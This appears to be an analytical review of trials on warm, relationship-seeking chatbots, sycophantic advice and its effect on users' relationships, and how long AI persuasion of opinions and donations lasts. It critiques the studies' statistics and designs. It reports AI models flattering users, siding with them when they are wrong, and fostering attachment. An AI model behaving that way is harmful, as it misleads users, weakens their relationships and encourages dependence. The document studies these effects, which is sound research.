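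Kirk and colleagues compare the decline to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. On this view, a chatbot that gushes or talks about its childhood reminds people that it is pretending. Heavy flattery might also put people off, and the trial can't separate the two effects. The calibration study makes it less likely that the decline came from Llama writing worse at λ = 1.

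The bend violates an assumption of Steinhardt's two-question scheme, that each additional amount of a behaviour has the same additional effect. A chatbot that behaves like λ = 1 with half its users and λ = 0 with the rest has the same average dose as one that behaves like λ = 0.5 with everybody, but the second would produce more attachment. An evaluator would need to know the distribution of doses across users and the effect of each dose.

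### Spending time to say goodbye

All the measures of wanting so far are self-reported. To get a behavioural measure, the team told participants at the end of the study that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. The pay was the same either way, so participants who said goodbye gave up their own time to do it. In the four-week trial, 43.9 per cent chose to say goodbye.

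This fits participants' self-reports in several respects. Those who said goodbye averaged 65.6 on separation distress, against 35.9 for those who left without saying goodbye. The goodbye rate was highest for moderately warm versions. It was also higher than the 28.0 per cent in the single-session trial (odds ratio 2.02, 95 per cent interval 1.74 to 2.33).

In the main comparison, however, participants with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than those with cold ones (p = 0.389), although they reported more distress at parting. This was because the coldest version also drew many goodbyes. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people were curious how such a stiff machine would respond. Of those who said goodbye to it, 15.8 per cent felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

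The curiosity explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result, and it weakens the measure. If curiosity can lead people to say goodbye to a cold chatbot, it can also lead them to say goodbye to a warm one, and so can politeness, which people have long shown towards computers. The single-session trial gives a rough idea of how many goodbyes come from curiosity and politeness alone, because few people can have grown attached in one session. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the remaining 16 percentage points or so would be the effect of a month's use. But people who turn up for twenty sessions may also be more likely to do optional tasks. A better measure would be how many people came back to the chatbot if it was still available after the payments stopped.

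### Recomputing the number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals in whom liking and wanting had diverged. They estimated each participant's trends in liking and separation distress, then grouped participants by whether each trend went up or down. The table shows the share of participants in each combination and, in brackets, the share expected if the two trends were unrelated.

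| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% (39.2%) | 12.7% (18.3%) |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% (29.0%) | 19.1% (13.5%) |

The researchers read the 23.4 per cent of participants in the lower left as showing signs of "dependency formation". That figure means little on its own. Liking fell for 42.5 per cent of participants and distress rose for 68.2 per cent, so if the two were unrelated, 29 per cent (0.425 × 0.682) would fall into this group by chance. The actual share was smaller because liking and wanting mostly moved together. The classification also ignores the size of the changes, so a person whose liking fell by one point in a month counts the same as one who came to strongly dislike the chatbot.

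The comparison between conditions is more informative. It uses the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine of how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to come to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk among the exposed − risk in the comparison group)

The original version of the paper gave a number needed to harm of 20 for warm against cold chatbots, with an odds ratio of 1.32. The revision gives 23, with an odds ratio of 1.28. Both pairs of figures are consistent with a risk of about 21 per cent among people with cold chatbots, which is equivalent to odds of 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340 for people with warm chatbots, or a risk of 0.340 / 1.340 = 25.4 per cent. The difference in risk is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 / 0.044 is 23. The same calculation with an odds ratio of 1.32 gives a difference of 5.0 points and a number needed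 to harm of 20.

The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate is imprecise. With roughly 800 people on each side, a difference of 5 points has a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 9 points, so the number needed to harm could be from 11 to more than 100. The team also used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and halve the p-value when they find it. In the original version, the p-value for warm chatbots (0.012) would stay below 0.05 if doubled, but the p-value for emotional against political topics (0.037, with a number needed to harm of 28) would not.

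The larger problem is that "harm" here means two trends moving in different directions, not an event such as a stroke, as it might in a drug trial. One of the trends depends heavily on how sad people felt in the week the study ended. The trial did not measure whether anyone lost sleep, neglected friends, or tried to cut down and failed.

### Health after a month

The team asked about health before and after the four weeks, using standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and contact with others. It combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warm chatbots made no detectable difference to either. The intervals make it unlikely that warm chatbots, compared with cold ones, worsened the average person's emotional or social health by more than about 0.1 standard deviations. The MIT and OpenAI trial could have missed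 a difference twice as large. Warm chatbots slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, by 2.89 points (1.67 to 4.12), but this benefit shrank over the month.

The topic of conversation may have mattered more. In the original version, people who discussed emotional topics finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.09 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.17). In the revision, the gap is 0.06, which is no longer distinguishable from zero if the margin of error is unchanged.

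Kirk and colleagues then compared both groups with the single-session trial to see which of them had changed. In the original version of the paper, a month of political debate was associated with emotional health 0.16 standard deviations higher (0.08 to 0.25), and a month of emotional conversation with almost no difference. The revised version gives the political benefit as 0.09 but keeps the same interval. That interval is centred on 0.165, so it fits the older estimate and was probably left in by mistake. The researchers conclude that emotional conversations do no direct harm but take up time that people could have spent on something that did them good.

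A comparison between non-randomised groups is weak evidence for that conclusion. A daily routine with a small payment is a more plausible cause of better emotional health than arguing with Llama about environmental regulations. Chance in the comparison group may also have contributed. In the original figures, the benefit was about 0.17 larger for politics than for emotional topics, although the two randomised groups were only 0.09 apart after a month. The remaining difference must come from the single-session trial, with people who had discussed politics ending up about 0.08 lower than those who had discussed their feelings, a gap that one conversation five weeks earlier is unlikely to have caused.

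Participants in the four-week trial were randomly assigned to topics, but the AI may not have caused the gap between the topic groups. Before and after every emotional conversation, participants rated how satisfied they were with some part of their lives and how much control they had over it. Doing this twenty times might lower anyone's mood, whatever they were talking to. Comparing these participants with a group that wrote about the same topics in a journal would have shown whether the chatbot made any difference.

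### Beliefs about AI consciousness

At the end of the month, participants answered one set of questions about whether AI assistants in general seem conscious, and another about whether they really are conscious and can feel things such as pleasure or pain. Most people remained sceptical, but those with warm chatbots scored 11 points higher on the first set and 5 points higher on the second. Unlike attachment, the belief that AI really is conscious kept rising with the dose up to λ = 1, so it was strongest among people who used that version, even though people found it less appealing.

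In the single-session trial, λ had no significant effect on these beliefs (+0.63, p = 0.569), and Kirk and colleagues infer that changing what people think about AI as a whole takes repeated contact. The timing of the questions could also explain the difference between the trials. The daily users had just talked to a chatbot that claimed experiences and feelings, and may have had it in mind when they answered a question about AI assistants in general, while the single-session group had not talked to it for a month. Asking some daily users the same questions a month later would have separated the two explanations. But all participants received a debriefing at the end that discussed AI consciousness and recommended reading on it, so a later survey would also have measured the effect of the debriefing.

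### From Llama to the chatbots people use

Some groups in the trial reported more attachment to chatbots than others. Heavy users of AI reported 11.4 points more separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, and ethnic minorities and religious participants also scored higher on several measures of attachment. Kirk and colleagues describe these groups as more susceptible, but the groups scored higher whichever chatbot they had. The team ran 104 tests of whether the combination of a warm chatbot and emotional topics affected some groups more than others, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The trial therefore gives no sign that warmth affects these groups more strongly, though tests of this kind need very large samples and could have missed a moderate difference.

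To compare commercial systems with the model used in the trial, the team gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 rated the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (0.69 to 1.21). The team also scored steered Llama in the same way, which let them convert the scores to λ. The median model from 2025 had an equivalent λ of 0.28 (0.22 to 0.39), between the unsteered model and the dose that produced the most attachment.

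This is the most complete working example so far of the division of labour that Steinhardt proposed, with λ as the common scale for the automated test and the human trial. But comparing models this way assumes that two models with the same score have the same effect on people, and the score comes from single replies to written test prompts. That assumption calls for caution. Gausen says the institute relies on human trials because, although automated tests can detect the behaviour, its effect depends on the user, the context and how long the contact lasts.

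Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues describe it as far smaller than the leading models of the time. A more capable chatbot with the same warmth score might tell better jokes or recall personal details less clumsily. People might then tire of it more slowly, in which case the fall from 11 points to 4 would overstate how fast the appeal of warmth fades. A better chatbot could also be useful enough to improve people's lives, so the lack of a health benefit might be specific to Llama. The results on memory do little to settle this. Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered them (83.6 per cent, against 33.0 per cent of those whose chatbot had no memory), yet memory made no difference to how much they liked it, which may only be because Llama made poor use of what it remembered.

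Researchers could test whether Llama's curve applies to other models by repeating a smaller version of the trial with a current commercial model at its normal settings. They would first score how much the model seeks a relationship, then use Llama's curve to predict separation distress, and finally compare the prediction with what participants report.

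## Three weeks of sycophantic advice and its effect on human relationships

The steering vector in the UK trials made Llama more sycophantic as well as warmer, so those trials could not isolate the effect of agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, varied only how far a chatbot sides with its user. They ran five studies with 3,075 American adults between January and April 2026, and preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for each. They wanted to know whether people who get advice from an AI that takes their side come to see their friends and family differently.

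### How the chatbots differed

All the chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone and format. The sycophantic chatbot was also instructed to agree with users and support their views. Language models tend to side with users even without such an instruction, so the researchers generated each neutral reply in two steps. A model first answered without any instruction on whether to agree, and a second call to a model then removed any remaining validation. For Studies 4 and 5, they added a challenging chatbot, which had the neutral chatbot's instructions plus a hidden exchange in which the user asks it to point out flaws and contradictions.

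The team confirmed the differences between the chatbots with tests before the studies, a judge model's scores of sampled conversations, and participants' ratings. The neutral chatbot is probably more even-handed than the products most people use, so making an ordinary chatbot less sycophantic might have a smaller effect than these studies suggest.

The first three studies each took a single sitting. In Study 1, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what support they would want with it, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted much more emotional support (0.77 standard deviations) and esteem support, such as validation (0.64), from a person than from an AI, but about the same amount of practical advice. In Study 2, 391 people discussed their problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher on the two kinds of support that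 people in Study 1 wanted more from a person, emotional (0.54) and esteem (0.73), but not on practical advice.

In Study 3, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, then talked to a chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26). The word "effortful" in the paper's title is based on the first result, which measures what people predicted right after one chat, not what they experienced in an actual conversation with that person.

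### Twelve conversations in three weeks

For Study 4, the team recruited 1,400 people who matched the US census by age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned them to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no AI. The analysis covers 1,364 of them, or about 340 per group if the groups were equal in size.

Participants who used a chatbot had twelve conversations, roughly one every other day, and answered questions after each session, each week and at the end. They chose from 16 topics, each involving a questionable choice, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these topics because uncritical validation could be harmful there, so the effects might be smaller for people who bring a chatbot milder problems. The group without AI completed only the first and last surveys and had no task in between.

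The table gives the differences between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Sycophantic minus neutral | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | −0.19 | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Feeling more understood by people than by the AI | −0.25 | < 0.001 |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | 0.719 |
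| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above the people in one's life | +0.11 | 0.080 |

The team had named four primary outcomes in advance: preferred source of advice, feeling understood by people, intellectual humility and self-flattering comparisons. Only preferred source of advice differed between the groups. Social satisfaction, which supports the paper's most striking claim, was an exploratory measure. The team also corrected for multiple tests within each hypothesis, not across all outcomes. Average satisfaction on a 7-point scale was 5.51 in the group with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 in the other group. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the other group about 56 per cent of the time, compared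 with 50 per cent if the chatbots made no difference.

Of the people with a chatbot, 84.3 per cent completed all twelve sessions, while 90 per cent of the group without AI completed both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in attrition between conditions (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36). The p-value matches a test of three groups, not four, so the test apparently covers only the chatbot groups. This is reassuring for comparisons between chatbots, but less so for comparisons with the group without AI, who had no conversations to tire of and quit over.

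### A neutral AI is not the same as no AI

Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one isolates the effect of agreement. Study 4 also had a group without a chatbot, which the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked, but the main article reports no results for it. The table below combines the two real satisfaction scores with three invented scores for people without AI to show why those results matter.

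| Invented score without AI | Effect of sycophantic AI | Effect of neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5.70 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 5.51 | 0 | +0.19 |
| 5.90 | −0.39 | −0.20 |

In the first case, making the chatbot neutral would remove the harm. In the second, the sycophantic chatbot does no harm and the neutral one makes people more satisfied. In the third, both chatbots make people less satisfied, and switching to the neutral one would remove only about half of the harm.

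The study may not be able to distinguish these cases. The researchers asked about social satisfaction in surveys during the three weeks, but the group without AI did not take those surveys, so a comparison is possible only if the final survey repeated the question. They also measured humility, self-flattery and feeling understood by people in all four groups, before and after the three weeks. But any difference from the group without AI would combine the effects of the chatbot and of thinking about one's questionable decisions twelve times.

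A short experiment can more easily put each participant through every condition. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant made ten decisions: some without AI, some after a few minutes with a baseline chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. Each person then serves as their own comparison. This design would not work for studying relationships, because researchers can't undo the effects of three weeks of flattery before the next condition starts.

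There is some evidence that even ordinary AI use affects social life. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and participants who took it met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, and some said they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

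If AI use displaces contact in this way, both the sycophantic and neutral chatbots in Study 4 may have displaced it. However, participants in the deactivation experiment knew they had given up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. The reduction in loneliness also persisted two weeks after they went back to AI, which is hard to explain by displacement unless the break had created new habits.

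### One conversation or twelve

A single conversation can appear to have a much larger effect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by showing that sycophantic advice is common. When given Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, 11 leading models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases. The team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right, by 1.03 points on a 7-point scale (0.81 to 1.26), and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.49 points (0.22 to 0.75).

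These figures depend on the comparison group. Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of what the user had done, so their result combines the effects of agreement and disapproval, each relative to a neutral reply. They acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval.

Results from Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that disapproval may account for much of the total. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. In Study 4, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. Perhaps criticism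 makes people reconsider their views, while agreement mostly leaves those views unchanged. Or a neutral reply may already reassure people, in which case removing a chatbot's flattery would not be enough to make them reconsider. In either case, the human effect in Steinhardt's scheme has no single value for sycophancy, because it depends on what the chatbot would have said instead.

Because the study lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues could ask about things that one session cannot change, such as how satisfying participants' recent dealings with other people had been. Participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the sessions, and this feeling rose more steeply with the sycophantic version, although the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. By contrast, the appeal of the warm chatbots in the UK trials declined.

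There is less evidence that harm accumulates. The shift towards the AI as a source of advice appeared early and then persisted, and participants' other ratings after each session stayed flat or fell slightly. The chatbots in Study 4 started afresh each session, and chatbots with a memory might produce a different pattern. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that giving models a user's history often made their personal advice more sycophantic, so a commercial chatbot with a memory could become more sycophantic over three weeks.

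### The other person in the relationship

Ibrahim and colleagues think that sycophantic AI raises the standard by which people judge each other. Their evidence is a mediation analysis in which the shrinking gap between how understood people felt by others and by the AI accounted for 41 per cent of the reduction in satisfaction. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the effect on its own.

The mediation analysis is weak evidence because of how the gap is constructed. A woman whose husband ignored her all week will feel less understood by people, which shrinks her gap, and will also be less satisfied with her social life, whatever her chatbot did. The gap will therefore predict satisfaction even if the chatbot has no influence on satisfaction. The sycophantic chatbot also shrinks the gap, by raising the AI's side of it, so the analysis can find an indirect effect where there is none.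 The difference in satisfaction between the groups doesn't depend on this analysis, but the cause of that difference remains unclear.

A bigger limitation is that every outcome relies on the user's account of the relationship, without the other person's. Lower satisfaction could mean that users now expect more from friends whose behaviour hasn't changed. Or users who keep hearing that they are right may have started to treat their friends worse, and the friends may have become less warm in return. Reports from friends or partners would help distinguish these explanations, because friends should notice a change only in the second case.

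Random assignment makes partners' reports especially useful. Assigning users to chatbots at random also assigns their partners at random, so the partners in each group start out alike on average. A later difference between the two groups of partners would then be an effect of the chatbot on people who never used it. Partners who don't know which version is in use also have less reason to bias their answers. But couples who agree to take part together may get on better than most, which would limit how far the results apply.

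Surveys that cover only users could record a harm as a benefit. In Study 4, the sycophantic chatbot's advice was less prosocial and more self-focused, and users reported stronger intentions to follow it. Someone who follows this advice and refuses to help her brother move house may report a satisfying week, even though her brother had to move without her help.

Cheng and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring the effect on the other person in a conflict by analysing letters that participants wrote to them. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of letters after non-sycophantic replies and 50 per cent after sycophantic ones. Researchers would have to ask the other person to find out whether they received an apology in real life and whether it helped.

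The finding that time with others did not change relies on participants' own estimates, which researchers could partly check against records of calls and messages, collected with permission. In a study like Study 3, these records could also show whether participants went on to call the person they had named. Researchers would still need reports from both people to learn whether the call was comforting or led to an argument.

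### Why users' choices do not measure benefit

In Study 5, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each of the three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic chatbot. The reported test statistic implies that the other two received 25.0 and 20.4 per cent. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ in how often they said they chose a chatbot because its advice was the most useful.

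The vote in Study 5 is reasonable evidence about how a conversation feels, and feeling understood is worth something. But the voters had seen only three turns from each chatbot and hadn't experienced the consequences, so their preference doesn't show that sycophancy is good for users, though a company could take it that way. In Study 4, users of the version that most voters chose were less satisfied with their social lives.

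Users also have trouble recognising one-sided advice. According to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots equally objective. In the live conversations, they rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to return with similar questions.

Using AI may change what people prefer. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a second paper on the MIT and OpenAI trial, reports that emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose to receive it. Asking long-term users which chatbot they prefer would then partly measure how the chatbot has changed their preferences. Companies also train models on users' ratings, which tends to make the models more agreeable. An evaluator who uses the same ratings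 to check the result will see an improvement whether or not anyone is better off.

Researchers could measure how far people's preference for a sycophantic chatbot misleads them about its effects. They would let people choose between a sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one, then randomly assign those who chose the sycophantic one so that half use it and half use the neutral one. A month later, they would compare the two groups, including reports from the participants' friends.

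## How long beliefs stay changed after an AI persuades someone

In the trials described so far, researchers questioned most people during a period of chatbot use or right after it, so the results don't show how much of any change remains once the use stops. Persuasion experiments are better suited to measuring this, because one conversation can measurably shift an opinion and researchers can ask the same person again months later. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that in nearly all experiments researchers had questioned people only straight after the conversation. A few teams have since questioned their participants again, which gives estimates of durability, the share of an immediate effect still present at follow-up.

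### What a shift on a scale means

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100 with a statement such as "Britain should tax frequent flyers more heavily." They then talk to an AI system instructed to argue for the statement, and rate their agreement again. A randomly chosen control group talks to an AI about something unrelated. If average agreement rises from 50 to 64 in the first group and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 13 points.

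People's reported agreement can rise by 13 points without their beliefs changing that much. Beliefs guide what people infer and do, so someone who has come to think a tax is fair should find the arguments against it weaker, think better of a party that proposes it, and perhaps sign a petition for it. But people may also report more agreement because they have just read ten arguments for the tax and can't think of any against it, or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find.

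Such demand effects are a particular risk here because participants can easily guess the hypothesis after 15 minutes of one-sided argument, but not after a chat about something else. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average shift in the meta-analysis of demand effects would be about 6 points, nearly half of the effect in the example. The experiments on Prolific suggest that the shift could be much smaller.

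Waiting is one way to find out. A wish to please the researchers should not last for months, whereas a changed belief might.

### Five to ten months later

The longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of its experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The AI systems were leading models of 2025 and 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific users to professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

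The AI systems persuaded people more than any group of humans did, apparently because they supplied more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the human debaters, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against them.

In September 2026, the team invited back all 4,055 participants in these experiments, and 2,782 (69 per cent) rated the same statements again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation (median 10). Among these people, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), indistinguishable from zero.

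Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattentive answers or a wish to please can't easily explain effects that last for months. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't explain the other 11 points, which faded. People may have believed the arguments and later forgotten them, or never believed them.

The AI systems' effect fell to 14 per cent of its original size and the human persuaders' to 5 per cent, but this is weak evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer. If the humans' effect had also fallen to 14 per cent, it would have been 1.0 points, which is well within the margin of error. The AI systems' effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans' (0.5 to 2.4), but this may be simply because it started larger.

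A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received a new £1 and decided again. Neither effect was detectable then, and the difference between Claude and the canvassers was 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0).

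The result makes it unlikely that Claude kept more than about a third of its original lead of 14.7 pence. It does not show that the effect on giving faded faster than the effect on opinions. If donations had kept 14 per cent of the effect, as opinions did, Claude would still have raised them by 3 pence. The study could have missed an increase that small, since even the immediate comparison with the control group had a margin of error of nearly 5 pence. Separately, the link between changed opinions and changed actions is often weak.

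### Allowing for the people who did not return

Nearly a third of the participants in the policy experiments did not answer the second survey. Hackenburg and colleagues used reweighting and bounding to check for differential attrition, in which the people who drop out differ between groups.

Reweighting makes the people who returned for the follow-up resemble the original sample. Suppose 40 per cent of participants under 30 return, and 80 per cent of older participants. Each returning participant under 30 then counts as 2.5 people (1 / 0.40) and each older one as 1.25 (1 / 0.80), which restores the original mix of ages. The method corrects only for characteristics that researchers have recorded. If some people ignored the invitation because the AI had irritated them, and nobody had asked about irritation, the weights would not correct for their absence.

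Researchers can use bounding to calculate how large the bias could be. One method, Lee bounds, removes the extra people from the group with the higher return rate, first assuming they have the highest scores and then assuming they have the lowest. Suppose 70 of 100 people return in the AI group, with an average agreement of 60, and 63 of 100 return in the comparison group, with an average of 55. The apparent effect is 5 points, but the AI group has 7 extra people, who can't be identified. If they are the 7 who agree most, with an average of 95, the other 63 average 56.1 and the effect is only 1.1 points. If they are the 7 who agree least, with an average of 15, the other 63 average 65 and the effect is 10 points. The true effect for people who would have returned from either group is therefore between 1.1 and 10 points, apart from sampling error. This assumes that being in the AI group made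 some people more likely to return and nobody less likely.

In the real follow-up, return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human, and the AI systems' lead appeared under both methods, which is good evidence for that lead. However, the 1.9-point figure comes from a comparison with the control group, and its interval starts at 0.4, so a small bias could account for much of it. The team also did not preregister the follow-up.

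### Earlier follow-ups

In the best-known earlier study, Costello and colleagues (2024) had more than 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 over three rounds, and contacted them again after ten days and two months. According to a summary in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025), belief fell by roughly 20 per cent on average and the reduction was still present after two months. Participants also became more sceptical of conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered, which suggests that the change went beyond their answer about one theory. In later work, Costello's team found that the debunking failed when the AI had to persuade people without evidence.

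Costello's team has since shown that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, but it is less clear whether those beliefs would last as long as the effects of debunking. Someone who gives up a false belief will keep coming across facts that support the correction, while someone who adopts one may come across facts that undermine it.

For political opinions, the main earlier evidence is from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). British adults discussed policy with GPT-4o and answered again a month later. By then, the effect had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points in one set of conversations (36 per cent remained) and from 9.0 to 3.8 points in another (42 per cent remained).

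Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. Their opinions shifted by 6.1 points at first and 3.0 points a month later. The conversation was clearly more persuasive at first, by 2.9 points, but this advantage had almost disappeared after a month. Measuring only immediate effects may therefore overstate how much interaction adds to AI's lasting influence on opinions.

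Corbett and Tangen compared conversation with reading in 375 people who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10 per cent of our brains. Some discussed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the myth they believed most strongly, some read a textbook-style passage about it, and the rest had a neutral chat with Claude. Right afterwards, belief in the myth was 9.8 points lower among those who had discussed it than among those who had read about it. After two months the difference was 8.1 points and no longer statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the two methods had converged.

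The textbook may have caught up, but the study doesn't show that it did. Although the gap lost significance, the first comparison included all 375 people and the second only the 311 who had answered every survey. Among those 311, the gap hardly changed, from 8.7 points at first to 8.1 two months later. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, reanalysed the data from all 375 and estimated that the gap had narrowed by 1.6 points (−5.1 to 8.2).

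The reanalysis also shows that an effect can shrink for reasons other than forgetting. Compared with the neutral chat, the dialogue lowered belief by 36.6 points at first and by 20.8 points after two months, a loss of 15.8. Belief rose by 6.0 points among people who had the dialogue. The other 9.8 points came from the neutral group, whose belief fell although nobody had argued with them. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean partly explains this fall, because the researchers had picked the myth that each person rated highest, and an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one.

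Dropout may also have affected these results, since 80 per cent of the neutral group returned after two months, compared with 88 per cent of the dialogue group and 92 per cent of the textbook group. To test this, the reanalysis estimated the missing answers, then shifted the estimates by up to 30 points in one group at a time. The effect relative to the neutral chat still shrank in every version, and the gap with the textbook did not detectably change.

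The dialogue did not lower belief in other psychology myths, whereas the conspiracy dialogues did lower belief in other conspiracy theories. This may be because conspiracy theories tend to support each other, while myths about psychology are separate errors.

In the smallest of these studies, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts that a participant had rated above 5 and a stricter view of those rated below 5. For other acts, the participant had a neutral conversation. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

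In a study by Teng and colleagues, a chatbot's effect on how people rated acts lasted two weeks but did not grow. For acts where the chatbot urged leniency, ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. The paper reports that the effect grew, but ratings in the neutral condition fell by the same 0.17 points over those two weeks. Relative to that condition, the effect was 0.47 points both right after the conversation and two weeks later.

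Regression to the mean is a concern here too, because the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction that regression would have taken them. The acts in the neutral condition started near the middle of the scale, so their ratings would not reveal regression. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out regression as the explanation. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed little and inconsistently, although someone who comes to see an act as less wrong might be expected to want a milder punishment. The chatbot had argued only about immorality, so the shift may have been too narrow to affect views on punishment.

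The table sets the follow-ups side by side.

| Study | Subject | Time since conversation | Effect at first | Effect later | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments (leniency) | 2 weeks | 0.47 of 9 | 0.47 of 9 | 100% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | British policy | 1 month | 8.8 and 9.0 | 3.2 and 3.8 | 36% and 42% |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | About a 20% reduction | Still present | – |
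| Corbett and Tangen, reanalysed | Psychology myths (against neutral chat) | 2 months | 36.6 | 20.8 | 57% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | British policy | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |

### Why one follow-up cannot fix a curve

A common way to summarise fading is a half-life, the time in which an effect falls by half. If an effect loses the same proportion every month (exponential decay), then

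half-life = months elapsed × ln 2 / ln(first effect / later effect)

The fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points over a median of ten months implies a half-life of about 3.6 months (10 × 0.693 / 1.915). Accounting only for the margin of error on the later effect, the half-life could be anywhere from 2 to 5 months. In the GPT-4o study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month, which implies a half-life of 0.7 to 0.8 months, or about three weeks.

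These estimates differ widely. A half-life of 3.6 months would leave 83 per cent of the effect after one month, about twice what the GPT-4o study found. A half-life of three weeks would leave less than a hundredth of a point after ten months, but the later study found 1.9 points.

Differences between the studies might explain some of this. The 2026 study used newer models and longer conversations, and told every model to rely on facts, while GPT-4o followed one of eight strategies chosen at random. The debaters in the 2026 study had also picked policies they expected to argue well. The subject probably matters too. People keep hearing about government policy from politicians and newspapers, which could erase the effect of one conversation, but few people regularly hear about myths in psychology.

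Persuasion might also fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards. Any part of the immediate effect that comes from politeness (a demand effect), or from arguments still fresh in the mind, should disappear within days or weeks, while real changes of belief could last much longer. The disappearance of the demand effect would then look like rapid forgetting.

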